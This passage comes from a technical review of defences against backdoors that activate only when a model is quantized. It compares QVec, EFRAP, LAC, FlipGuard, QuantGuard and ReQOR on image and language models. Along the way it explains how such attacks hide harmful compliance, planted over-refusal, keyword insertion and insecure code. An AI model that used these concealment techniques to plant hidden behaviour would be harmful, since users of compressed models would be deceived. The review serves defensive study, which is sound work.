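| Keyword, LLM.int8() | 0.07 / 39.0 | 92.9 / 39.3 | 2.73 / 37.9 | 0.07 / 38.2 |
| Keyword, FP4 | 0.07 / 37.4 | 80.4 / 35.5 | 0.07 / 35.0 | 0.07 / 34.5 |
| Keyword, NF4 | 0.07 / 37.6 | 89.3 / 38.9 | 0.07 / 30.7 | 0.07 / 31.9 |
| Refusal, LLM.int8() | 1.6 / 39.0 | 25.9 / 39.1 | 7.2 / 38.7 | 3.4 / 36.1 |
| Refusal, FP4 | 2.4 / 36.0 | 60.7 / 33.3 | 3.73 / 32.8 | 10.3 / 30.1 |
| Refusal, NF4 | 2.7 / 36.4 | 39.5 / 38.8 | 7.07 / 33.5 | 6.87 / 39.6 |

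QVec returned the keyword rate to its full-precision level in all three formats. It was less successful against refusals. In FP4, the refusal rate fell from 60.7% to 10.3%, still more than four times the full-precision rate. Noise reduced it to 3.73% and also left the model with a higher MMLU score than QVec did.

Random noise has no preferred direction, so its success on Gemma-2B weakens the argument that a defence has to follow δ. The image results are more favourable to QVec. On the 4-bit ResNet-18 that Qu-ANTI-zation attacked on CIFAR-10, for example, the same amount of noise left the ASR at 96.56%. Ten times as much left it at 97.33% and reduced accuracy to 84.70%. Yang and colleagues also stress that the right amount of noise varies between models and attacks, so a defender would have to guess it.

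In the NF4 keyword test, QVec lowered the MMLU score by 7.0 points, from 38.9 to 31.9, although the paper describes the MMLU scores as preserved. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25. The correction therefore reduced the model's margin over guessing from 13.9 points to 6.9, removing about half of its measurable knowledge. The corrected score is 82% of the uncorrected one. If the search applied its utility rule to these scores, τ must have been no higher than 0.82, well below the 0.95 and 0.98 in the image experiments.

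### Choosing α without seeing the attack

Yang and colleagues present QVec as a defence that needs no trigger samples, and they assume the defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's goal. Such a defender can compute δ but would have difficulty choosing α, because the algorithm picks the value with the lowest ASR, which the defender cannot measure.

Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues say that the defender should evaluate the ASR "if attack samples are available". The utility rule still applies without attack samples, but it only excludes some values of α. It provides no basis for choosing among the remaining values, which always include α = 0, the setting that does nothing.

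The published results also leave it unclear how the researchers chose α. Any value that passes at τ = 0.98 must also pass at τ = 0.95, so a search for the lowest ASR should never do worse at the looser setting. But on MobileNetV2 with Tiny-ImageNet and the 4-bit Egashira attack, the ASR was 12.86% at τ = 0.95 and 1.69% at τ = 0.98. Variation between runs could explain a small reversal, but this one is large. Either the two figures come from attacked models that differed substantially, or the search followed some other rule. If it chose the largest α that passed, the result would suggest that a stronger correction can leave more of the backdoor in place.

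Seo and colleagues list QVec among the defences that rely on attack-specific feedback. In their comparison, they fixed α at 0.3 for every model, which suppressed most of the attacks but lowered MMLU scores by between 5 and 11 points. With a fixed value, defenders don't need attack samples when they apply QVec. But 0.3 came from Yang and colleagues' experiments on attacks they had planted themselves, so it is a sound choice only if an unknown attack resembles those.

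### When the correction goes past the original

Yang and colleagues also tested QVec on StarCoder-1B, a small code-writing model. The attack makes the quantized model write insecure programs. The researchers measured code security, the share of programs in which an automatic checker finds no vulnerability. They used a separately attacked model for each of the three quantization formats, so the full-precision figures differ across them.

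| Format | Full precision | Attacked and quantized | With noise | With QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 49% | 2.7% | 48.4% | 77% |
| FP4 | 76.8% | 3.4% | 66.9% | 90.0% |
| NF4 | 79.7% | 4.7% | 63.9% | 88.8% |

If QVec only cancelled the effect of quantization, the 8-bit model would have returned to about 49%. It reached 77%, higher even than the 64.1% that Egashira and colleagues measured for StarCoder-1B before any attack. Noise restored the 8-bit model almost exactly to its full-precision level. Yang and colleagues still judge noise insufficient for this task, but their judgment fits the 4-bit results better than the 8-bit one.

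They take the overshoot as further support for the task-vector interpretation, and the way the attack works suggests why they may be right. Egashira and colleagues made the released model W look safe by training the harmful model H on secure code. The compression difference therefore contains H − W, the reverse of that training. Subtracting αδ adds α(W − H) to the weights, which amounts to extra training on secure code. Random noise would have no such effect. If this explanation is right, δ has a meaningful direction, but that direction reflects the attacker's efforts to disguise the model as well as the harmful behaviour.

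Part of the gain could also come from how security is measured, because a model that can barely program can still score well. When Egashira and colleagues added heavy noise to Phi-2, its full-precision code security rose from 98.0% to 99.8%, while its score on HumanEval, a test of programming ability, fell from 48.7% to 9.8%. StarCoder-1B shows no such collapse under QVec. In the 8-bit test, it scored 11.3% on HumanEval, against 11.1% at full precision, although its score on MBPP, another programming test, fell from 22.2% to 20.2%. The MMLU rule offers little protection here, because the attacked 8-bit model already scored 25.7, about what guessing would give, so further damage could hardly lower its score.

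Overshooting made code more secure, but it could be harmful with other behaviours. To disguise the over-refusal attack, Egashira and colleagues trained the model to answer questions that the harmful version refused. Overshooting would amplify the effect of that training, which might make the model too willing to comply. The refusal experiments don't show whether this happens, because they measured only how often the corrected model refused harmless instructions, not whether it still refused dangerous ones.

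### Conditions under which QVec does not apply

Yang and colleagues assume a fixed rounding rule, so their claims do not cover quantizers that round at random. Such a quantizer would produce a different δ on each run, and the δ the defender subtracts might not match the one in the deployed model. Their claims also exclude quantizers that adapt their rounding to the model.

QVec assumes that the quantization tool is trustworthy, so it offers no protection against QURA and LLMQuA, two recent attacks cited in the QVec paper that plant a backdoor by altering the tool's code. In these attacks, the attacker controls both the measurement of δ and the final rounding. QVec also does not cover extensive fine-tuning after quantization, because such fine-tuning changes the weights from which the defender calculated δ.

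QVec does not address ordinary backdoors, which are already active at full precision. Such a backdoor is present in both W and Q(W), so there is no reason to expect their difference to contain it.

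## What does the subtraction do to individual weights?

QVec subtracts αδ from every weight, but the user deploys only Q(W'), and the second quantization erases most of the changes. A weight that moves from 0.27 to 0.261, for example, still rounds to 0.3. The subtraction affects the deployed model only through the weights that now round to a different grid value. Yang and colleagues do not calculate how many weights do so or how much error this adds, but for an evenly spaced grid both follow from the definitions. The calculations below are not theirs, but they help to test their arguments that QVec counteracts the gap that quantization creates and that it works because of the direction of δ.

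### Which weights change

The rounding error e equals −δ, so subtracting αδ is the same as adding αe. Since W = Q(W) + e,

W' = W + αe = Q(W) + (1 + α)e.

The correction stretches each weight's distance from its grid value by a factor of 1 + α. The weight then rounds back to the same grid value unless the stretched distance exceeds half a step, which happens only if

|e| > s / (2(1 + α)).

At α = 0.3, the threshold is 0.385s. A weight with a larger error crosses the midpoint between its two neighbouring grid values and rounds to the other one. It can't go further as long as α is below 1, because |e| is at most s/2, so the stretched distance is less than a full step.

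This assumes that the second quantization uses the same step as the first. It does if the quantizer sets the step so that the largest weight in each group lies exactly on the grid. That weight has no rounding error, so the subtraction does not change it, and with α below 1 no other weight can exceed it.

In the earlier example of four weights with a step of 0.1, the threshold at α = 0.3 is 0.0385. The first and fourth weights have errors of 0.04 and 0.049, so they change.

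| | W | Q(W) | W' | Q(W') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.352 | 0.4 |
| Second weight | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.261 | 0.3 |
| Third weight | −0.12 | −0.1 | −0.126 | −0.1 |
| Fourth weight | 0.449 | 0.4 | 0.4637 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.939 | 0.9 | 0.9507 | 1.1 |

The unit makes the model refuse whenever the sum exceeds 0.92. At full precision the sum is 0.939, but quantization lowers it to 0.9, which switches the unit off. The correction raises the sum to 1.1, so the model refuses again. However, the corrected sum overshoots the full-precision value by 0.161, whereas the uncorrected sum is only 0.039 below it. If the threshold had been 1.0, the unit would have been off in both the full-precision and the ordinary quantized model, and the correction would have switched it on by mistake.

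In a large model, the share of weights that change depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, the share is

p = α / (1 + α),

which is 23% at α = 0.3. These are the weights with the largest errors relative to their step, and each of them ends up on the grid value that nearest rounding rejected. QVec therefore does almost the same thing as the preliminary experiment by Li and colleagues, who reversed the rounding of the 10% of weights with the largest errors. Under the even-spread assumption, an α of 0.11 would change that many. The idea of a malicious task vector led Yang and colleagues to the formula, but the deployed model can be described without it, as a model with its least certain roundings reversed.

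### What the changes cost

A weight with an error of size x moves to a distance of s − x from its original value, so its squared distance from that value rises by (s − x)² − x² = s² − 2sx. The rise is close to zero when x is almost s/2, because the two grid values are then about equally far from the original, and it grows as x gets smaller.

With evenly spread errors, the mean squared distance between W and Q(W) is s²/12. Adding up the rise over all the weights that change gives a mean squared distance between W and Q(W') of

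(s²/12) × (1 + 6p²).

At α = 0.3, p is 0.231 and 6p² is 0.32, so the correction increases the mean squared distance between the deployed and original weights by about 32%. For the four weights in the example, the sum of squared errors rises by about 42%, from 0.0053 to 0.0075.

Yang and colleagues set out to shrink a different distance, the gap between W' and Q(W'). Under the same assumptions, the mean squared gap is

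(s²/12) × (2 − (1 − α)³) / (1 + α).

This is larger than the original s²/12 for every α between 0 and 1.

| α | Share of weights that change | Rise in squared distance from W to Q(W') | Rise in squared gap between W' and Q(W') |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 5% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 17% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 32% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 29% | 49% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 119% | 11% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 150% | 0% |

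The gap is widest at an α of about 0.35, in the middle of the range where QVec worked best in Yang and colleagues' tests. The opposite step, adding δ to W, closes the gap because it gives Q(W), which is already on the grid, but Q(W) is the backdoored model. A small gap is therefore a poor measure of safety, and QVec must work for some other reason. Most likely, the reversed roundings disturb an arrangement of weights that the attack depends on.

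### Uneven grids and clustered errors

NF4's uneven grid has narrow intervals near zero, where most weights lie, and wide ones at the ends. The rule for a single weight still holds with s replaced by g, the width of the interval that contains the weight. A weight changes if it lies in the middle part of its interval, which again makes up a share p of the width.

The weights within an interval are also unevenly spread, because a bell curve slopes. A steady slope doesn't change the totals, since the surplus of weights on one side of the midpoint offsets the shortage on the other. Only the curvature of the distribution changes the share, so the figures of 23% and 32% should be roughly right for NF4 when errors are otherwise ordinary. However, a large weight in a wide outer interval moves much further than a small weight near zero.

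How the errors cluster matters more. If every error were smaller than 0.385s, QVec at α = 0.3 would change no weights, and the defended model would be identical to the undefended one. If the errors clustered just below s/2, a very small α would change nearly all the weights while barely increasing the distance.

The attack by Egashira and colleagues could produce the second kind of cluster. Its final stage trains the model to behave well using projected gradient descent, which returns any weight that leaves its permitted interval to the nearest edge. The weights that this training pushes hardest therefore tend to end up at an edge. In at least one of the targeted formats, that edge is also a rounding boundary, so a weight there has an error of nearly half a step. If these weights account for much of the behaviour, reversing the largest errors would be an efficient way to remove it. Histograms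 of e / s for an attacked model and a clean one would show how many weights lie near a rounding boundary in each.

Li and colleagues give a more general reason to expect the behaviour in weights with large rounding errors. The full-precision model is harmless and the quantized one is backdoored, so rounding must produce the whole difference, and a larger error gives the attacker more room to create it. They checked this on a ResNet-18 attacked with PQBackdoor, one of the three image attacks they tested. For the same number of weights, rounding the weights with the largest errors in the opposite direction defended better than doing so for those with the smallest errors, although reversing a small error moves the weight further from its original value.

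### Does the direction of δ matter?

Yang and colleagues' main evidence that direction matters is that the shuffled δ needed a larger α than the true one (about 0.8, against 0.2 to 0.4). Shuffling preserves the correction's mean, variance and overall length, but gives each weight another weight's value. They conclude that a correction of the same size is much less effective when it points in the wrong direction.

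The shuffled control matches the size of the correction before quantization, but not its effect on the deployed weights. The true δ moves every weight towards its rounding boundary. The shuffled values move about half of the weights back towards their own grid values, and the size of each move is unrelated to the weight's distance from the boundary.

Suppose again that the errors are evenly spread and the step s is the same throughout the layer. The shuffled correction shifts each weight by up to αs/2 in either direction, with an average size of αs/4. The probability that a weight crosses a boundary equals the size of its shift divided by the step, so the share of weights that change is α/4.

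| α | Weights changed by true δ | Weights changed by shuffled δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 7.5% |
| 0.4 | 29% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 20% |

The shuffled version changes about 20% of the weights at its best α of 0.8, and the true δ changes between 17% and 29% at its best values of 0.2 to 0.4. The two versions may therefore have worked best at different values of α because each had to change a similar number of weights.

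The true δ should preserve accuracy better than a shuffled one even in a model with no backdoor. It changes the weights with the largest errors, where a change adds least to the distance from the original, while a shuffled δ also changes some with smaller errors. When each changes 20% of the weights, the mean squared distance from the original rises by 24% with the true δ (at α = 0.25) and by 64% with the shuffled one (at α = 0.8). Better accuracy with the true δ would therefore not show that it encodes a malicious task.

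A fairer control would count how many weights QVec changes in each layer, choose the same number at random, and round each to its other neighbour. A second control would change the same weights as QVec but move each one step in the opposite direction. If the attack survived both controls and failed only under QVec, the direction would matter. If it failed under all three, that would be because the backdoor tolerates few changes of any kind. Both controls move the weights further from their original values than QVec does, so the comparison would also need to report accuracy.

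Li and colleagues' comparison of large and small errors is the closest existing test, since it holds the number of reversals constant. It shows that the choice of weights matters, at least for one attack on one image network. It doesn't test direction separately, because every reversal moved a weight to its second-nearest grid value.

### Why random noise sometimes works

Gaussian noise added before quantization also changes a quantized weight only when it pushes the weight across a rounding boundary. Noise with standard deviation σ has an average size of about 0.8σ. If the weights are evenly spread and the noise is small compared with the step s, the fraction that change is therefore about 0.8σ/s.

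The fourth weight in the example, 0.449, shows how little noise may be needed. It is 0.001 below the midpoint between 0.4 and 0.5, so noise with σ = 0.001 moves it across in about 16% of draws. When that happens, the sum rises from 0.9 to 1.0 and the unit refuses again. The first weight, 0.34, is 0.01 from the nearest midpoint, or ten standard deviations, so the noise almost never moves it across.

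The formula predicts that a given amount of noise will change only a seventeenth as many weights at 4 bits as at 8, because the 4-bit step is 17 times as large for the same range of weights. Yang and colleagues' noise tests on CIFAR-10 image classifiers support this prediction for the Egashira attack. The table gives clean accuracy first and ASR second, both in per cent.

| Noise σ | ResNet-18, 8-bit | ResNet-18, 4-bit | MobileNetV2, 8-bit | MobileNetV2, 4-bit |
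|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.31 / 97.49 | 93.75 / 97.47 | 93.62 / 97.31 | 92.87 / 97.34 |
| 0.0001 | 94.06 / 7.92 | 93.53 / 93.46 | 93.10 / 18.69 | 92.50 / 97.03 |
| 0.001 | 93.99 / 6.77 | 93.43 / 31.37 | 92.84 / 5.78 | 91.51 / 82.77 |
| 0.01 | 89.45 / 43.07 | 88.37 / 67.73 | 84.31 / 1.24 | 69.81 / 32.79 |

The smallest amount of noise nearly disabled the attack on the 8-bit ResNet-18 but had little effect on the 4-bit one. With a step of 0.006, as in the earlier 8-bit example, this noise would change only about 1.3% of evenly spread weights. Its large effect on the 8-bit model is consistent with the idea that the attack leaves important weights at the edges of their intervals. Noise of any size pushes about half of the weights at an edge across the boundary, while subtracting a multiple of δ pushes all of them across, which could explain why noise often weakens the attack without removing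 it completely.

The share of changed weights doesn't fully explain how well noise works. On ResNet-18, the ASR rose again when the noise increased from 0.001 to 0.01. Noise was also much less effective against Qu-ANTI-zation, which does not confine weights to intervals. On the 8-bit ResNet-18, its ASR was 98.18% with σ = 0.0001, 65.32% with 0.001 and 25.61% with 0.01. The right amount of noise therefore depends on both the quantization step and how the attacker arranged the weights, and the defender can measure only the quantization step. In language models, Seo and colleagues found that σ = 0.01 severely damaged utility, while σ = 0.0001 left an ASR of up to 47.56%.

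Changing the grid itself has equally uneven effects. Li and colleagues tested ACIQ, a quantization method that chooses a different range for the grid to preserve accuracy, on 8-bit ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. It reduced the ASR of an attack called CompArtifact from 99.87% to 1.12%, but left the ASR of Qu-ANTI-zation at 97.91% and of PQBackdoor at 99.12%. Defenders can't rely on different rounding boundaries to break an attack, although this can happen by chance.

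### Choosing each rounding directly

If the defence works by changing how weights round, a defender can choose the roundings directly instead of shifting the weights before quantization. QURA, the attack in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025), instead chooses roundings to plant a backdoor.

EFRAP (Error-guided Flipped Rounding with Activation Preservation) was the first defence built on this idea. Li and colleagues developed it in 2024 because reversing the largest rounding errors was unreliable at 4 bits. They suspected that some weights serve both the backdoor and normal classification, so a defence has to be limited to reversals that don't harm normal classification too much.

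EFRAP gives each weight a variable C between 0 and 1, where 0 means rounding down and 1 means rounding up. C starts at the fractional part of the weight divided by the step, so for a weight of 0.27 and a step of 0.1 it starts at 0.7. EFRAP then adjusts these variables one layer at a time to minimise the sum of three terms.

1. The flipping term is low when a weight rounds away from its nearest grid value. It counts each weight in proportion to its rounding error, so the weights with the largest errors are under the most pressure to flip.
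2. The activation term is the squared difference between the layer's outputs with the original and the quantized weights, measured on clean images. The outputs of a layer are also called its activations.
3. The penalty term, 1 − 4(C − ½)² for each weight, is zero only when C is exactly 0 or 1, so it pushes each variable towards a definite choice.

After the adjustment, weights with C above ½ are rounded up and the rest are rounded down. The defender needs unlabelled clean images amounting to 1% of the dataset, but doesn't need triggers or have to measure the ASR. Quantizing a ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet took about seven minutes on one graphics card.

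The activation term allows reversals to offset one another. In the four-weight example, QVec reversed the first and fourth weights, which raised the sum to 1.1. Also reversing the second weight would lower that weight from 0.3 to 0.2 and bring the sum back to 1.0. The unit would still refuse, three of the four roundings would differ from the attacker's plan, and the output would be 0.061 from its full-precision value instead of 0.161. QVec cannot produce this combination at α = 0.3 because it treats each weight separately and the second weight's error is below the threshold.

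Li and colleagues tested the terms on a 4-bit ResNet-18 attacked with PQBackdoor.

| Terms used | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.31% | 96.74% |
| Flipping only | 51.47% | 5.73% |
| Flipping and activation | 84.36% | 1.68% |
| All three | 85.16% | 2.33% |

Flipping alone removed most of the backdoor but also much of the model's accuracy, and adding the activation term restored the accuracy. The experiment did not test the activation term without flipping, so it does not show how much of the protection comes from keeping the layer's outputs close to their full-precision values.

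Across three attacks, two datasets and two bit widths, ResNet-18 had an attack success rate of at most 4.25% with EFRAP and at least 96.37% with no defence. Clean accuracy was higher with EFRAP than in the undefended quantized model in all 12 cases. Li and colleagues suggest that removing the backdoor frees capacity for the main task. The activation term could also explain the gain, since they adapted it from earlier work on making quantized models more accurate.

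They also tried to defeat EFRAP by training a backdoor to survive reversed rounding. The attack succeeded 98.57% of the time when they reversed the rounding of every weight, but only 1.74% of the time under EFRAP. They think it failed because EFRAP reverses the rounding of a selection of weights that the attacker had not trained for. Training the backdoor against EFRAP's own selection would be a harder test.

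EFRAP was less reliable in Yang and colleagues' later experiments. On an 8-bit VGG13 attacked with Qu-ANTI-zation, it left an attack success rate of 47.48%. On a 4-bit MobileNetV2 trained on Tiny-ImageNet and attacked with Egashira's method, it left an attack success rate of 38.62% and reduced clean accuracy from 32.58% to 19.52%.

Two defences from 2026 apply similar ideas to language models. FlipGuard, by Zheng and colleagues, modifies the weights with the largest rounding errors. Seo and colleagues tested it with its parameter k fixed at 15%. If k is the share of weights whose rounding FlipGuard reverses, this setting corresponds to QVec at α = 0.18. The mean squared distance from the original weights should then rise by 13.5%, compared with 32% for QVec at α = 0.3.

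The results fit that estimate. FlipGuard reduced average MMLU scores by 0.38 to 2.86 points in the four models, much less than QVec did in the same tests, but it left more of the attacks in place. For example, it lowered the rate of one planted refusal behaviour in Gemma-2-2B from 100% to 33.11%. According to Seo and colleagues, FlipGuard, like QVec, also relies on feedback from the attack to choose its setting.

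Zheng and colleagues' other defence, QuantGuard, avoids this problem. *Breaking the Rounding Trap* presents it as a defence to apply before quantization. Like EFRAP, it uses gradients to optimise the rounding decisions instead of applying one threshold to every weight, and it needs no feedback from the attack. Seo and colleagues ran it with 1,000 harmless instructions, the same number as in the original study. They tested 36 combinations of model, attack and behaviour, and averaged the results for each over the quantization formats. QuantGuard brought the ASR to 3.78% or less in 35 of them. In the remaining combination, a Gemma-2-2B model trained to comply with harmful requests, the ASR was still 63%. Each model's average MMLU score changed by between −0.30 and +1.41 points.

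All of these methods choose between two neighbouring grid values, so they depend on a reasonable grid. Suppose an attacker adds one enormous weight to the group in the example, which stretches the step from 0.1 to 1.5. All four weights now round to 0, and the sum falls from 0.939 to 0. At α = 0.3, QVec changes only weights with an error above 0.577, and the largest error is 0.449, so it changes nothing. Reversing a rounding by hand would turn 0.34 into 1.5, which is also far from the original value. No choice of rounding can restore the group while the step stays this large. Seo and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. Against an attack that plants such outliers, QuantGuard left the average ASR at 69.42%, compared with 68.17% in the undefended models.

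### Correcting the activations

Layer-wise Activation Correction (LAC), the other defence from 2024, moves each quantized layer's output towards its full-precision value instead of choosing roundings. Li, Cai and colleagues, who proposed it, found that quantization shifts the activations of the units involved in a backdoor even when the input is harmless. The shift is larger on triggered images, but the defender can still measure it on harmless ones.

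The defender has no triggered images, so LAC includes a module that estimates how activations would be distributed on them. The module uses the full-precision model's batch normalization statistics, running records of the mean and spread of each unit's activations during training. The attacker trained the full-precision model to classify triggered images correctly, so these records probably reflect both triggered and clean images.

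In Yang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18 with Tiny-ImageNet, LAC reduced attack success rates from 96.60–99.69% to 0.32–7.25%, and accuracy was at most about 1.3 points below that of the undefended model. Like EFRAP, it did poorly on the 4-bit MobileNetV2 under Egashira's attack, where the attack success rate remained at 36.74% and accuracy fell to 20.40%.

Neither method transfers easily to language models. Large language models generally don't use batch normalization, so LAC has no data from which to estimate the triggered activations. Seo and colleagues point to a broader problem with generating text one token at a time. Each token becomes part of the next input, whereas an image classifier processes one fixed input. A small error in one layer changes the inputs to later layers and can change the next token, so the full-precision and quantized models may soon be processing different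 text. The difference between their activations at a given layer then includes errors from earlier layers and tokens as well as the error that layer introduces.

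## Which part of the compression difference carries the harmful behaviour?

Seo and colleagues designed a defence, ReQOR (Repairing Quantized Operators via Subspace Restoration), to separate the error that a layer introduces from the error it inherits. ReQOR adds a small correction to each quantized layer to restore the full-precision output in a limited number of directions. It needs a few harmless prompts, but no attack samples, training or ASR measurements. Researchers can choose which directions to restore, so they can also use ReQOR to test which parts of δ the harmful behaviour depends on.

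### Separating a layer's own error from inherited error

Suppose a layer receives the input a in the full-precision model and a slightly different input a' in the quantized model, because the layers before it have already introduced errors. Its two outputs then differ by

W a − Q(W) a' = e a' + W (a − a').

The first term is the layer's own contribution, its rounding error e multiplied by the input. The second term is the effect of the change that earlier layers caused in the layer's input.

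For example, a layer might have a single weight of 0.34, which compression rounds to 0.3. If the layer's input is a = 1 in the original model and a' = 0.8 in the compressed one, the outputs are 0.34 and 0.24, a gap of 0.1. The layer's own rounding error contributes 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032 of this gap, and the error inherited from earlier layers contributes 0.34 × 0.2 = 0.068. Adding the full 0.1 at this layer would overcorrect if the defender also repaired the earlier layers.

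Seo and colleagues remove the inherited part by giving both versions of the layer the same input, a'. They take a' from the quantized model because the harmful behaviour appears only when that model runs. The two outputs then differ only by e a', which they call the same-state operator discrepancy and we call the output discrepancy.

They also compared the hidden states (the activations passed from layer to layer) of full-precision and quantized models on identical text. The states differed more in attacked models than in clean ones, but the layers with the largest excess varied between attacks. A defender therefore could not use this comparison alone to decide which layers to repair.

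### How ReQOR restores a few directions

The output discrepancy has one number for each output of the layer. A direction is a fixed pattern across those outputs, such as "raise the first and lower the third by half as much". ReQOR uses singular value decomposition, which finds the patterns that account for most of a collection of discrepancies and ranks them by how much each accounts for.

1. Run the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and let it generate up to 16 tokens for each.
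2. At each linear layer, record the inputs a' and calculate the output discrepancy e a' for each one.
3. Stack these discrepancies into a matrix and find its singular directions.
4. Keep the r leading directions as the columns of a matrix B. The number r is the rank of the repair.
5. Add the correction BBᵀe to the layer, so that its output for an input a becomes Q(W)a + BBᵀe a.

Multiplying e a by Bᵀ measures how much of the discrepancy lies along each chosen direction, and multiplying the result by B gives the correction to add back. For any input, the repaired layer matches the full-precision layer exactly along the chosen directions and the quantized layer in every direction at right angles to them. The defender has no strength coefficient to tune.

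Since e = −δ, the repaired layer has the effective weights Q(W) − BBᵀδ. ReQOR subtracts only the part of δ that affects the chosen outputs, rather than all of δ, which would restore W. It stores this part separately at higher precision as two thin matrices, B and Bᵀe. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a rank-32 repair adds 262,144 numbers to the 16.8 million quantized weights. The correction does not have to fit the rounding grid, so it can help even when an attacker has used an outlier to enlarge the rounding step.

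Seo and colleagues test two versions of ReQOR. Low-rank ReQOR restores 32 directions per layer, a number they took from earlier work instead of tuning it on the attacks. Full-span ReQOR restores every direction that appeared in the calibration data. It still does not fully restore W, because 50 short prompts do not reveal all the directions in which a layer's output can change.

### A two-output example

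Consider a layer with two inputs, two outputs and a rounding step of 0.1. The first row of each matrix produces the first output.

| | Full-precision weights W | Quantized weights Q(W) | Rounding error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 0.32, 0.20 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.02, 0 |
| Second output | 0.10, 0.44 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0.04 |

The larger rounding error, 0.04, affects the second output. That output accounts for 80% of the total squared weight error, so the leading direction of e is the one that changes the second output.

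Now suppose the harmless prompts produce two inputs, (4, 1) and (4, −1). The output discrepancies are (0.08, 0.04) and (0.08, −0.04). The first output component now accounts for 80% of the squared discrepancy, because the first component of each input is four times as large in magnitude as the second. The leading direction of the discrepancies is therefore a change in the first output component. The table shows what happens to the input (4, 1) when the defender can restore only one direction.

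| Version of the layer | First output | Second output | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 1.48 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Quantized, no repair | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.08 and 0.04 |
| Leading discrepancy direction restored | 1.48 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Leading weight-error direction restored | 1.40 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

If the model refuses harmful requests only when the first output exceeds 1.45, quantization stops it from refusing them. Restoring the leading discrepancy direction makes it refuse again, but restoring the leading weight-error direction does not. A large rounding error has little effect if the input it multiplies is nearly always small, and none if that input is always zero.

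### Which directions stop the attacks

Seo and colleagues compared choices of directions in three settings, each with a different model, attack and behaviour. One used the attack by Egashira and colleagues to make Gemma-2-2B comply with harmful requests. The other two used the later attacks Q-Misalign and ACL, which also rely on projected gradient descent. In each setting, they restored either the 32 leading directions in every layer, the 32 weakest, or 32 drawn at random from the span of the observed discrepancies. The table gives the ASR averaged over an 8-bit format and the 4-bit formats NF4 and FP4. For the random directions, the average also covers five draws.

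| Setting | No repair | Leading 32 | Random 32 | Weakest 32 | Full span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, keyword insertion, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.44% | 0% | 64.31% | 75.11% | 0% |
| Q-Misalign, refusal, Llama-3.2-3B | 17.78% | 0% | 12.36% | 15.78% | 0% |
| Egashira, harmful compliance, Gemma-2-2B | 88.89% | 0% | 85.42% | 86.22% | 0% |

Restoring the 32 leading directions therefore stops all three attacks, while restoring most other sets of 32 does not. But the comparison equalises only the number of directions, not how much error each repair removes. The observed discrepancies in these models span about 675 to 850 directions per layer. If the random choices are uniform, 32 of them capture on average only 4% to 5% of the squared discrepancy, while the single strongest direction captures 32% to 40%. A stricter test would restore random directions until they removed as much error as the leading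 32. If the attack survived that, the particular directions would matter, and not only the amount of error.

The second comparison was between output discrepancies and raw weight differences. Seo and colleagues built a correction of the same rank and size from the singular directions of e itself, without using any inputs. The table shows the ASR averaged over the three settings and three formats.

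| Directions restored per layer | From output discrepancies | From raw weight differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30.00% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 12.37% |
| 4 | 0% | 2.22% |
| 8 | 0% | 1.93% |
| 32 | 0% | 0.74% |

With one direction per layer, the discrepancy-based repair stopped the attack in all nine cases and added only 2.5 to 3.6 MiB to each model. Repairing the leading weight direction instead left an ASR of 63.78% on Gemma-2-2B and 76% in the worst single case. The singular directions of e would matter most if the inputs were equally strong in all directions, but a real layer's inputs are concentrated in a few directions, as in the two-output example.

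In *QERA*, which concerns accuracy rather than harmful behaviour, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2024) studied corrections that reduce the weight error of a quantized RoBERTa-base, a small language model. Running the correction procedure for five rounds instead of three lowered the weight error in every layer, but for a correction of rank 8 it increased the error in the model's final output.

The weight-based repair caught up as the rank grew, and at rank 4 it already removed most of the attack on average. Seo and colleagues conclude that their directions are more efficient for a given size, but that a large enough general repair can also suppress the behaviour. They say the experiment does not establish a malicious subspace, meaning a set of directions that belongs only to the backdoor.

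### What changes in an attacked model

Seo and colleagues quantized the original, unattacked versions of the same three models to test whether the leading directions were just those that ordinary quantization produces. If so, attacked and clean models should look alike.

| Model | Size of discrepancy, attacked relative to clean | Share in leading direction, clean | Share in leading direction, attacked | Overlap of leading directions |
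|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.21 | 25.2% | 40.0% | 0.325 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.17 | 22.4% | 32.1% | 0.321 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.15 | 16.2% | 32.0% | 0.134 |

The number of directions hardly changed, but the discrepancy grew by 15% to 21%, and a much larger share of it fell along one direction. Multiplying the squared size ratio by the shares gives a rough estimate of where the growth occurred. In Qwen2.5-3B, the squared discrepancy along the leading direction was about 2.3 times as large as in the clean model, while the rest grew by only about 17%.

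The overlap between two single directions is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so it ranges from 0 when they are at right angles to 1 when they are the same. Overlaps of 0.325 and 0.134 therefore correspond to angles of about 55 and 69 degrees between the leading directions of the clean and attacked models, which means the attack changed the leading direction substantially. But the attacked models also kept part of the ordinary quantization pattern, since two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions would typically have an overlap below 0.01. A repair along the leading direction corrects both the change made by the attack and the part of the ordinary quantization pattern that remains.

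The comparison cannot show that the new part is harmful. The two training stages that planted and hid the behaviour could also have changed the pattern of rounding errors in ways that the behaviour doesn't depend on. Training a model in the same two stages on harmless examples, then quantizing it, would help separate these effects. Defenders also can't use the comparison as a detector without a matching clean model.

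### Why the calibration inputs matter

In principle, a defender could collect the inputs from either model. Seo and colleagues compared the two choices at rank 1 across the same nine cases. They collected inputs in three ways: from text the model generated itself, from a supplied answer fed to it (teacher forcing), or from the prompt alone.

| Collection method | Quantized model's inputs, average ASR | Quantized model's inputs, worst ASR | Full-precision model's inputs, average ASR | Full-precision model's inputs, worst ASR |
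|---|---|---|---|---|
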